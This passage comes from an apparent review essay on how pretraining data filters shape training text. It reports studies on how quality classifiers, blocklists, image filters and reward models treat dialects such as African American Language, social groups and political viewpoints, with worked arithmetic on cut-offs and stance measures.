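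The model correctly identified whether a passage came from C4 or FineWeb 87% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine-learning researchers with unlimited time. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the passages, the model's accuracy fell to 83% with a sentence-by-sentence prompt and to 66% with one that also discouraged lists and line breaks. Single-word counts from the original passages alone gave 63% accuracy. The datasets can therefore be told apart partly by layout, partly by vocabulary and partly by subject.

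The traits that distinguish a dataset also pass into models trained on it. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, one trained on RefinedWeb, one on DCLM and one on FineWeb-Edu, and had each generate text from a single opening token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched the generated text to the right dataset 89.15% of the time, almost as often as it did for the datasets' own text (89.76%). In another test, they used models trained on a known mix of sources. For most sources, the share of generated passages that resembled the source was close to its share of the training data.

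The traits a filter selects for thus reappear in what a base model writes when nobody steers it. Some of these traits are trivial. DCLM's text, for example, is easy to recognise partly because the software that extracted it from web pages put blank lines between sentences. Subject matter also carries over, and FineWeb-Edu's passages stand out for their focus on science and teaching. A classifier can reach this accuracy from layout and topic alone, even if the three models express the same opinions.

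## Whether filters remove dialects and social groups

A text filter has no information about who wrote a page, so it can put a group at a disadvantage only if the group's pages differ from other people's in something that affects the score, such as subject, length or spelling. Researchers have tested for this by running filters on text whose authors they know something about. Most filters keep more text from some groups than from others, but many of the gaps are small, and subject matter explains a good part of them.

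### Student newspapers from richer and poorer areas

Gururangan and colleagues wanted text by many different people writing in similar circumstances, so they chose American high school newspapers. They collected 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019, from 1,410 schools whose newspapers used the same website template. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using 240 million words of reference text and the same amount of raw Common Crawl. Their classifier distinguished the two with 92% accuracy.

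They gave each article a score between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores for each school. A regression on 968 schools then estimated how much each feature of a school or its area changes the average score when the other features stay the same. Its main terms are

score = … − 0.069·(rural share) + 0.059·(degree share) + 0.010·log₂(home value) + 0.006·log₂(students)

The rural share is the proportion of the county's population living in rural areas, and the degree share is the proportion of adults in the ZIP code with at least a bachelor's degree. Public schools scored 0.015 higher than private ones.

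Each effect is modest. Doubling home values, for example, adds one percentage point, but the features tend to occur together. One school might be in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults nearby have degrees, and another in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% do. If homes near the second school cost a quarter as much and it has a quarter as many students, the formula puts the first school about 11 points ahead (5.5 + 2.4 + 2.0 + 1.2).

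The regression has an R² of 0.14, so these features together account for 14% of the variation in schools' average scores.

Subject is probably one of them. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces from the same newspapers, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The regression on schools doesn't control for subject, so urban schools may score higher because their students write more about national politics, because their prose is more formal, or both.

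When Gururangan and colleagues added each school's racial make-up to their analysis, the shares of Black and Hispanic students were not significantly associated with scores, while a larger share of Asian students was associated with higher scores. Home values were no longer significant, possibly because schools with more Asian students tend to be in areas with expensive homes. These results are weak evidence about dialect, because teachers shape some of the articles and students may avoid dialect in a school newspaper.

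The schools are not a random sample either. The poorest may have no newspaper online, and the richest may have built their own sites. Schools within the same ZIP code can also have very different resources.

### GPT-3's filter and other judges of quality

A defender of the filter could argue that students at well-funded schools write better articles because they get more help with their writing. Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three kinds of human judgement about other texts, but they did not have anyone grade the newspapers.

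The filter's scores for 9,900 articles from news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable did not differ significantly from its scores for 7,700 articles from sites rated as unreliable. One article from an unreliable site called COVID-19 a "so-called 'pandemic'" and scored 0.98.

They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for people who speak another language. The correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was 0.12, so grades accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation. The filter's scores varied far more with the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group averaged 0.05. Test takers tended to write about personal experiences when answering the travel question.

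Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored below non-fiction and novels, and also below amateur fan fiction.

These results make it hard to defend the gap between schools as a difference in accuracy or skill. They are compatible with the two-axis view, which doesn't require the filter to agree with examiners or prize juries. On that view, the gap could be a side effect of a useful filter. Whether the side effect matters depends partly on how strictly developers apply the filter.

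### How a strict cut-off widens a small gap

Because developers keep only the highest-scoring pages, a small difference between two groups' average scores becomes a large difference in the share of their pages kept. Suppose the scores of a large group and a small group both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the small group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If a developer keeps the top 10% of all pages, the cut-off is about 1.28 standard deviations above the large group's average and 1.78 above the small group's. About 10% of the large group's pages reach it, compared with 3.7% of the small group's, so a page by the large group is 2.7 times as likely to be kept.

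The table shows this ratio for other cut-offs and for a smaller gap.

| Pages kept | Averages 0.1 standard deviations apart | Averages 0.5 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Top 1% | 1.3 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |

Repeating the best pages, as Olmo 3's developers do, adds to the effect. If the two groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation, the large group's pages are 3.1 times as likely as the small group's to be in the top 5%.

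GPT-3's filter has no fixed cut-off, but its rule for keeping pages has a similar effect. The filter is 1.8 times as likely to keep an article that scores 0.41 as one that scores 0.30, so even the 11-point gap between the two imaginary schools would noticeably change the mix of text.

### Website owners, their work and their countries

*AboutMe* extends the question from students to people and organisations across the English-language web. Many websites have an "about" page where the owners describe themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million such sites and took the "about" page and one other random page from each. Software used the "about" page to identify the site's topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the person's occupation, and the country. The researchers ran ten filters on the other page. Four were quality classifiers with different reference corpora, one measured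 perplexity under a model of Wikipedia, one applied Gopher's rules, and four identified English.

Topic mattered most, especially for the quality classifiers. In regressions that also included continent, page length and type of owner, many topics had stronger effects than any other factor. Gopher's rules don't mention topic, but they removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from law sites. In some of the topics that filters removed most often, the researchers found many lists of product names and specifications, from pages that had probably relied on pictures.

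These preferences carry over to occupations, because people write about their work. The researchers kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages in one test and removed only the bottom 10% in another. A filter that ignored occupation would keep about 10% of every occupation's pages in the first test and remove about 10% in the second. The table gives the occupation or role with the largest share of pages kept in the first test and the one with the largest share removed in the second.

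| What the filter treats as good text | Best in the first test | Worst in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents (38% kept) | Home inspectors (33% removed) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43% kept) | Home inspectors (31% removed) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32% kept) | Quilters (25% removed) |
| Wikipedia, with a classifier | Laureates (35% kept) | Wedding planners (21% removed) |
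| Wikipedia, by perplexity | Law clerks (30% kept) | Jewellery designers (17% removed) |

All five filters gave lower scores to pages by people in occupations rated less prestigious in a survey. The relationship was statistically significant but small. Prestige cannot be the whole explanation, since the table shows that game developers' pages score well mainly when the filter learns from what Reddit users like to read.

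All the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editors and individuals write more casually. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Organisations did worse partly because many of them sell things, and product pages score badly. But they also did worse than individuals within the same topic under nearly every filter. Their pages were shorter and more repetitive and contained more symbols. A filter can therefore penalise better-funded writers whose pages look like advertising.

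Websites from Asia did badly under several filters. The language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains some of this, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in one low-scoring topic, equipment and product quality. But Asian sites still had the lowest scores from all four language identifiers after the researchers controlled for topic. Some of their pages mix English with another language or repeat the same text in both. In other cases, the software failed to recognise English that contained many foreign names.

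If national wealth were behind these differences, a country's average score should rise with its gross domestic product. The researchers found no significant relationship.

*AboutMe* probably understates the problem with language identification, because the researchers included only pages that one identifier had rated more likely English than not. They did not try to infer anyone's race or gender, since few people state these on their sites and guesses could be wrong. They also tested each filter alone, but developers apply several in a row.

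### African American Language in pretraining data

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many African Americans use. It has its own grammatical rules. In "he be driving", for example, "be" marks a habit, and a speaker can leave out "is" in "he at home". *Data Caricatures* compares AAL with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on sites such as Wikipedia. The researchers searched 12 pretraining corpora for documents in AAL, using a detector that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data on the places where people posted them. These are some of the results:

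| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering | 0.18% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of documents labelled African American Language (AAL) is 200 times as high in RedPajama-v2 as in FineWeb-Edu, although the RedPajama-v2 figure comes from a sample and could be off by half. These two corpora also differ in more than their filters. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a better comparison, because Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu by applying the educational score to FineWeb. The AAL share fell by a factor of about 30, so the educational filter must have kept pages overall about 30 times as often as it kept pages labelled AAL. Many of the AAL pages may have failed because of their subject, since few song lyrics or fan pages would be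 useful for teaching.

The researchers also tested 16 filters directly, including language identifiers, a toxicity filter and many quality filters. They took pages from RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained on Wikipedia. This may be because Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. *AboutMe* found that a Wikipedia classifier favoured music sites.

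Thirteen out of 16 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the detector, which often seems to be wrong. Three annotators who speak AAL and have studied linguistics read about a thousand of the texts that the detector had found in C4. They saw features of AAL in 45% of the texts that it rated between 50% and 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or names of artists, such as Lil Wayne.

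If the detector does no better on RedPajama-v2, most of the pages labeled AAL in the filter test contained no AAL. Some may have been keyword lists, which any good filter should remove. The pages labeled AAL were also about two thirds as long as the others on average, and some quality filters give longer pages higher scores. The test shows that filters remove a larger share of the pages labeled AAL than of other pages, but not how much of the difference is due to dialect.

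Even the genuine AAL in C4 poorly represents how people talk. Annotators saw features of AAL in some texts but judged about half of those texts unlikely to be by a native speaker, including some posts in which companies imitated AAL to sell things. At least 12% of the documents that the detector found in C4 shared phrases of eight tokens or more with hip hop lyrics.

A second experiment in *Data Caricatures* avoids most of the detector's mistakes on web pages by using texts from known sources: transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers, hip hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than both the lyrics and the tweets, so AAL can score comparatively well when it is ordinary conversation. But few websites publish such transcripts, and most of the AAL that the researchers could trace to a known type of website came from entertainment sites. A developer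 who relaxed the filter would mainly recover more lyrics and social media posts, and would have to look for everyday AAL outside the usual crawl, with its speakers' agreement. The experiment did not include conversations in White Mainstream English, so it cannot show whether filters treat the two dialects equally in the same situation.

### Lists of banned words

The difference between the two versions of C4 comes from a harm filter that removed every document containing any word on a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with the same dialect detector. The filter removed 42% of documents labelled AAL and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

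The list includes the word "sex" and several slurs. It applies regardless of who is speaking, although some Black speakers use one of those slurs among themselves without giving offence. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed documents that contained "lesbian" or "gay". They found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the documents with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay", and some of these were about same-sex marriage. They recommend that developers stop using blocklists.

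These gaps are much larger than those in the newspaper study, and the mechanism is easier to see. But the list explains only a small part of why AAL is so rare in C4. Without it, the share of documents labelled AAL would be 0.11% instead of 0.07%. The rest must be due to which web pages developers collect and what other filters they use.

### Image filters

Image filters show a similar pattern. Developers of image datasets often score each picture and its caption with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches an image, and discard the poor matches. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from the web and kept the top 30%. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions that mentioned other identities, even though the filter was meant to remove poor matches, not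 unacceptable subjects.

Hong and colleagues also describe "exclusion amplification", in which a filter removes more of a group that was already under-represented. They ran face recognition software on a sample of images and found 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 64% more after. A difference in pass rates of only 3.8 percentage points produced this change.

The filter did not always favour the largest group. When the researchers grouped faces by race, pictures in the Black group passed most often, followed by those in the white group and then the Asian group. Software guessed which group each person belonged to in all of these comparisons, and such software makes more mistakes with some people than with others. Some of the differences may also come from the websites, because pictures from a site with careful captions will pass often whoever is in them.

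### Dialect in reward models

On the two-axis view, developers could repair an imbalance in pretraining data during post-training, but this would be harder if post-training tools had the same weakness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers during post-training. They used 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted the questions and answers into African American Language (AAL) with 20 grammar and spelling rules.

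A reward model is correct when it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in White Mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher, but when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher.

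All 17 models also scored the AAL version of an answer lower than the original. The gap ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, about as large as the gap in the worked example above or larger. The models scored the AAL version lower even when the question was also in AAL. Training with them would therefore push an assistant to answer AAL questions in White Mainstream English.

The rules may exaggerate the effect. AAL speakers who checked the spelling rules in earlier work rated the results 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural, so a reward model could give an answer a lower score because it looks odd. Mire and colleagues therefore also used 2,365 pairs in which people had written the AAL text, mostly tweets, and other people had translated it into White Mainstream English. Nine of the 17 models scored the AAL version higher, six scored the translation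 higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were not answers to questions, whereas reward models normally score answers. Still, the results make a general tendency to score AAL lower much less certain than the loss of accuracy.

It is also unclear whether assistants should answer in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used AAL than when it used standard English. People can want a model to understand AAL without wanting it to reply in it. For them, the errors of judgement matter more than the preference for standard English, and those errors are a failure of capability.

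### Models trained with and without a filter

The most direct evidence on whether filtering makes a model worse at a dialect comes from harm filters. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and others on three filtered versions of it. Each version excluded documents that a toxicity classifier had scored above a set limit, and the three limits left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The researchers also tried methods that steer a trained model away from toxic text.

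The strictest training filter cut the chance that a model would produce something toxic at least once in 25 unprompted attempts from 16% to 4%. But Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity also made models worse at covering text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Toxicity classifiers tend to give African American Language (AAL) higher scores than other English, so removing the text they rate as toxic also removes AAL.

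*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same kind of damage. After detoxification, models wrote worse continuations of text in AAL. The researchers attribute this to the toxicity classifiers' training data, in which AAL and mentions of minorities were too often labeled toxic.

Quality filters might do similar damage. Wettig and colleagues' results point that way, because the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. They did not test dialects separately. A proper test would train two models on the same crawl and the same number of tokens, with a quality classifier applied to only one of them. If L is a model's average loss on a dialect, the extra harm to AAL is

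(L_AAL, filtered − L_AAL, unfiltered) − (L_WME, filtered − L_WME, unfiltered)

where WME is White Mainstream English. If filtering raised the loss by 0.30 on AAL and by 0.10 on White Mainstream English, the extra harm would be 0.20. The subtraction matters because a filter that selects textbooks could make a model worse at all casual writing, in any dialect.

Material for such a test already exists. *Dolma* (2024) uses tweets in AAL, among other texts, to compare models trained on different versions of a web pipeline, although Albalak and colleagues list Dolma among the corpora built without a classifier-based quality filter. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) offer a public benchmark, *Paloma*, that includes tweets in AAL and in White-aligned English. They also trained six one-billion-parameter models in the same way on six well-known corpora. Those corpora differ in their sources as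 well as their filters, so either could explain a gap between two of the models.

Magnusson and colleagues warn against reading too much into such scores, since a model that predicts a community's writing well may still lack the skills the community values. A full test would also ask both models the same questions in each dialect and count the correct answers.

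## Whether filters shift political viewpoint

A quality filter with no rule about politics still changes the balance of opinion in the training data if one side's pages tend to score higher. It can also remove political pages in general and leave the balance much the same. In the open datasets that researchers have measured, more filtering changes the balance only slightly and in no consistent direction. Post-training text is far more one-sided than the web text.

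### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents in open datasets

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political leaning of the training data for several open models, including Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. They drew random samples, usually of about 200,000 documents, because the datasets are too large to read in full. Samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents from Olmo 2's pretraining data had almost the same proportions of left-leaning and right-leaning text, so random variation between samples matters little.

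In the 2026 revision of the study, two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were prompted to consider a document's vocabulary (such as "estate tax" or "death tax"), its positions, and what it emphasised or left out. Neutral covered balanced political writing and all non-political writing, such as programming tutorials. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document got the left or right label.

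Ceron and colleagues tested both models on 2,923 American news articles that human annotators had already labelled. Each model agreed with the annotators about 70% of the time. Both recognised about 70% of the right-leaning articles but only half of the left-leaning ones, so they would underestimate the left's share of news. They may also mislabel neutral pages, which make up about 94% of the web text. If they labelled 1% of neutral pages as left or right, about one in six of the pages labelled political would be neutral.

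Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to about 6.3 in the revised study. To see what filtering does, we can compare the broad mix that Olmo's developers use for most of pretraining with the more heavily filtered mix they use near the end:

| Training data | Political documents | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
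| Olmo 3, broad mix | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, more heavily filtered mix | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 2, broad mix | 5.8% | 2.75 |
| Olmo 2, more heavily filtered mix | 7.0% | 3.12 |

In Olmo 3, filtering cut the share of political text by nearly a fifth but lowered the left's share of that text only from 64% to 62%. In Olmo 2, the filtered mix has a larger share of political text, and the left's share of that text is 76%, up from 73%.

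The two pairs of rows are not directly comparable, because the Olmo 2 figures come from an earlier classifier based on Llama 3.1. It mislabelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. The left-to-right ratio of these errors is 2.6 to 1, close to the ratio it found in Olmo 2's broad mix, so some of the apparent lean may be classifier error. Such error doesn't explain why the ratio is higher in the filtered mix, since the same classifier labelled both.

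The mixes also draw on different sources. Olmo 3's filtered mix includes instructions and worked reasoning, which lower the share of political text regardless of how the filter affects web pages. A clean test would measure one set of web pages before and after applying a single filter.

### The balance on separate issues

A single left-to-right ratio can hide movements that cancel out. Ceron and colleagues also had a language model record whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. From their counts for Olmo 2, one can work out what share of the documents that took a position took the left-wing one:

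| Policy, with the left-wing position | Broad mix | Filtered mix |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded social welfare (support) | 77% | 65% |
| Free-market economic policy (oppose) | 76% | 70% |
| Restrictive financial policy (oppose) | 78% | 70% |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights (support) | 79% | 76% |
| Environmental protection (support) | 80% | 83% |
| Open foreign policy (support) | 62% | 65% |
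| Restrictive migration policy (oppose) | 59% | 64% |
| Law and order (oppose) | 58% | 69% |

The filtered mix is further right on four issues and further left on the other four. The two largest changes, on welfare and on law and order, are about 11 points each, in opposite directions. So the filtered mix did not move left in general, even though the overall ratio rose. The labels are rough, and Ceron and colleagues consider them adequate only for broad patterns. They also note that opposing a restrictive financial policy (spending cuts and debt reduction) isn't always left-wing.

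### Where each side's text comes from

On the linked view, a filter shifts viewpoint only where viewpoint and style are correlated, and they are correlated in Olmo 2's data. Among the 25 most common sources in the broad mix, well-known news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones, compared with 14% and 1% in the filtered mix. Blogs supplied 12% of the left-leaning documents and 17% of the right-leaning ones in the broad mix, and 7% and 21% in the filtered mix. A filter that ranks edited news above blogs will therefore tend to favour left-leaning documents, even if it can't detect opinions.

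The sources within each side changed too. The right-leaning part of the broad mix includes some traditional conservative journalism, from *National Review*, the *Telegraph* and the *Spectator*. In the filtered mix, that part is almost all blog posts, and its other notable sources include Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites. A model could be trained on as much right-leaning text as before and still learn a narrower range of conservative views.

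For Olmo 3, Ceron and colleagues checked their labels by counting pages from 94 American news outlets that annotators had classified. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the broad mix and right-leaning ones 0.20%. In the filtered mix, the figures were 0.10% and 0.02%. News from these outlets became about ten times rarer, and the left-leaning outlets' share of it fell from 85% to 80%. Since 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, a dataset with the same number of pages from every outlet would still have a large left-leaning majority. The check is therefore better evidence of the change between the mixes than of the size of the lean.

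### The missing comparison with the unfiltered web

These measurements can't show what the earlier filters did. Even Olmo 3's broad mix contains only a small fraction of the pages its developers started with. If the first round of filtering caused most of the political shift, comparing two filtered mixes would not reveal it. Ceron and colleagues argue that curation has little effect on a corpus's politics, because the stances on the eight policies in four pretraining datasets with different recipes were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the developers of all four had filtered their data, and much of it came from the same web.

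Two corpora can correlate highly and still differ in how strong their stances are. If one corpus were 10 points further left than another on every issue, the two would correlate perfectly. The Pile and Olmo 3's broad mix differed significantly in strength of stance on five of the eight issues.

C4 offers some indirect evidence, because its developers cleaned it with simple rules and a list of banned words rather than a quality classifier. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) uses language models to judge C4's text on 15 political topics from several assigned perspectives. C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, and was fairly balanced on economic topics. Evidently, a corpus can lean left even without a classifier that favors Wikipedia or news. The list of banned words is very unlikely to have caused the lean on LGBTQ rights, since it removed many harmless pages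 that mentioned gay people. The more likely cause is the web itself, or the part that Common Crawl collects.

The result on economics doesn't match Olmo 2's data, where three quarters of the documents with a position on free-market policy opposed it. The corpora, questions and labelling methods all differ, so it remains uncertain how far web text leans left or right on economics.

### The higher ratio in post-training data

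The post-training data was the most one-sided text in the study, and its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text reached about 6.3 in the revised results. In Olmo 2's example answers, the ratio was almost 12 to 1. Few of those roughly 193,000 examples were political, with 2,863 leaning left and 242 leaning right. On environmental protection, 304 examples were in favor and nine were opposed.

Part of this imbalance may come from safety training. Stereotypes, inclusive language and harmful requests were common topics in the Olmo 3 examples, and a classifier that treats social justice as a left-wing theme could label a polite refusal to repeat a stereotype as left-leaning. Quality filtering of the web did not produce the imbalance, whatever its cause. Developers select or write these examples to shape an assistant's conduct, and under the two-axis view, this is where values would enter.

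### Filter scores and Republican votes

The comparisons so far are between whole datasets. The school newspaper study instead compares scores within one type of publication, and it seems at first to show a political preference. In an appendix, Gururangan and colleagues added each county's Republican vote share in the 2016 presidential election to their regression. Its coefficient was −0.114, so other things being equal, a newspaper in a county that voted 70% Republican would score 4.6 points lower on average than one in a county that voted 30% Republican.

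When the analysis included vote share, vote share was strongly significant, but home values and the rural share of the population no longer were. These features are hard to separate because rural counties tend to vote Republican. Gururangan and colleagues left vote share out of their main analysis. They thought wealth and geography were more plausible influences on students' writing than parents' politics, and that the 2016 election was probably unusual.

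Their reasoning is sensible, but the regression can't show which factor is responsible. It also classifies articles by where the students live rather than by what they argue, so an article in favour of gun control from a Republican county is grouped with the county's other articles. The study therefore supports the claim that the filter gives lower scores to writers from conservative places, but provides little evidence about how it scores conservative arguments. The filter also gave its highest scores to opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election, so unlike the extra filtering in Olmo 3, it may increase the amount of political text.

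### From the data to the model's stances

Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the data with those of trained models. They used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. They varied the wording and the instructions and collected 2,160 answers per statement. For both models and datasets, they measured stance as

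stance = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree)

Stance scores run from −1 to 1. If a model agrees 1,620 times and disagrees 540 times, its stance is 0.5. Across the eight policies, the correlation between datasets' stances and models' stances averaged 0.87.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each correlation rests on only eight points. With a sample that small, a value of 0.87 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.98. The datasets are also so similar that a model would match almost any of them, including ones it never trained on. To link a model's politics to its training data, researchers would need corpora with different politics and would have to show that each model reflects the politics of the corpus it was trained on.

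The base models' stances were weak, because their answers often contradicted each other when the wording changed. The post-trained Olmo models answered more consistently and mostly leaned the same way as the base models. Pretraining may have set that lean, but the one-sided post-training data would push the same way. Ceron and colleagues say they can't fully separate these influences.

An older experiment deliberately changed the politics of the training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) removed hateful posts, then continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, each from news sites and from Reddit. They scored each model on the political compass, a 62-question test that rates social and economic views on separate scales from −10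 to 10.

Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. The largest highlighted change came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where lower numbers are more liberal. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the news corpora moved RoBERTa by 0.64 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic one. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

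So partisan text can change a model's stances, which supports the training claim for viewpoint. But each of these corpora came entirely from one side, whereas the additional filtering in Olmo 3 changed the left's share of political text by less than two percentage points. The effect of such a small change on a model would probably be hard to detect. The comparison is loose because Feng and colleagues started from finished models, and a small imbalance throughout pretraining might have more influence than a large one added at the end.

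### Whether an accuracy filter is biased

Some developers may want to filter for truth. If outlets on one political side are less accurate on average, such a filter will remove more of that side's text. There is good evidence of such a difference in what people share on social media, at least in the United States.

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended more of the conservative users than the liberal ones, but the conservative users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. This was still true when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, or when only Republicans did. Seven other datasets gave similar results. In a survey of 16 countries that Tech Policy Press describes,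 conservatives also shared more false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that a politically neutral policy against misinformation should be expected to affect conservatives more.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) identified misleading posts using Community Notes rather than fact-checkers. This system on X marks a post as misleading only when users with differing views agree. It flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not noticeably overrepresented on the site.

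A simple model shows why a neutral rule has unequal effects. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction k₁ of accurate pages and a smaller fraction k₀ of inaccurate ones, whichever side they are on. If a_L and a_R are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning pages that are accurate, then

(share of left kept) − (share of right kept) = (a_L − a_R) · (k₁ − k₀)

The filter keeps the same share of each side's pages only if both sides are equally accurate or the filter can't detect accuracy at all. In an invented example, suppose 80% of the left's pages and 60% of the right's are accurate, and the filter keeps 90% of accurate pages and 20% of inaccurate ones. It then keeps 76% of the left's pages and 62% of the right's. If both sides started with equal numbers of pages, the left's would make up 55% of those kept.

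Whether this filter is biased depends on the definition of bias. Under one definition, a biased filter treats equally accurate pages differently because of their politics. This filter doesn't, so the unequal result reflects a difference in the pages. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Mosleh works, similarly says in its summary of the Twitter study that if conservatives' greater sharing of misinformation can explain why they were suspended more often, the suspensions are not evidence of a biased policy.

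On the other reading, the reason for the removal doesn't matter. The filter has made one side's arguments rarer, and a model trained on the result may represent them less well. Someone also has to decide what is accurate, and commentary in the libertarian magazine Reason on the Twitter study raises the objection that people disagree about what counts as misinformation. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a survey in which readers were more likely to accept news as factual if its politics matched their own.

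The ratings by Republicans alone are strong evidence against the claim that hostile raters created the gap. If people favour their own side, Republican raters should have been lenient towards conservative sites, yet the gap remained. These ratings don't rule out bias in which posts get checked, because raters may agree about the posts they see even if their own interests or someone else's choices determine the selection.

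A developer can accept the first reading and still act on the second. In the example, including the accurate right-leaning pages 1.26 times on average would restore the original balance without adding any inaccurate ones. Olmo 3's developers already repeat some pages up to seven times. But someone would have to label pages by politics and decide which balance is right, and there is no particular reason to assume the web's own balance is fair.

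### Where a neutral rule stops being neutral

The equal-treatment defence works only if the filter measures how accurate pages are. GPT-3's filter does not, since it gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores. If it favours one political side, its developers cannot justify this by saying that side is more accurate.

Filters that rate whole outlets are also harder to defend. Suppose an outlet with a poor rating is accurate on seven pages out of ten. A filter that blocks the outlet discards the accurate pages too, but keeps equally accurate pages, and some inaccurate ones, from well-rated outlets. If poorly rated outlets are mostly on one political side, accurate pages from that side are less likely to be kept than accurate pages from the other. The filter then fails the test of equal treatment even if every outlet's rating is correct.

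The evidence about misinformation should also be applied to web text with care, because most of that evidence concerns what people share, which can differ from what sites publish. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* reports a correlation of −0.93 across seven social media platforms between how right-leaning the shared news was and its quality. But users of the right-leaning platforms also shared more high-quality right-leaning sources than users elsewhere, so a filter could remove unreliable text and keep plenty of conservative text. The difference can also vary over time. Research cited in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* found that over 90% of articles from fake news sites before the 2016 election supported Trump, but this result from one campaign doesn't describe conservative writing in general.

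An accuracy classifier can have political leanings. Feng and colleagues trained their partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, using the same fact-checked examples for each. Versions previously trained on left-wing text were stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and missed more from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. Versions previously trained on right-wing text showed the reverse. Overall accuracy barely reflected these differences, ranging only from 86.0% to 88.6%. Combining models with different leanings raised it to 90.9%. A developer who wants a fair accuracy filter could use such a combination, and should compare error rates for each side instead of relying on the overall score.

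### Reward models trained to prefer true statements

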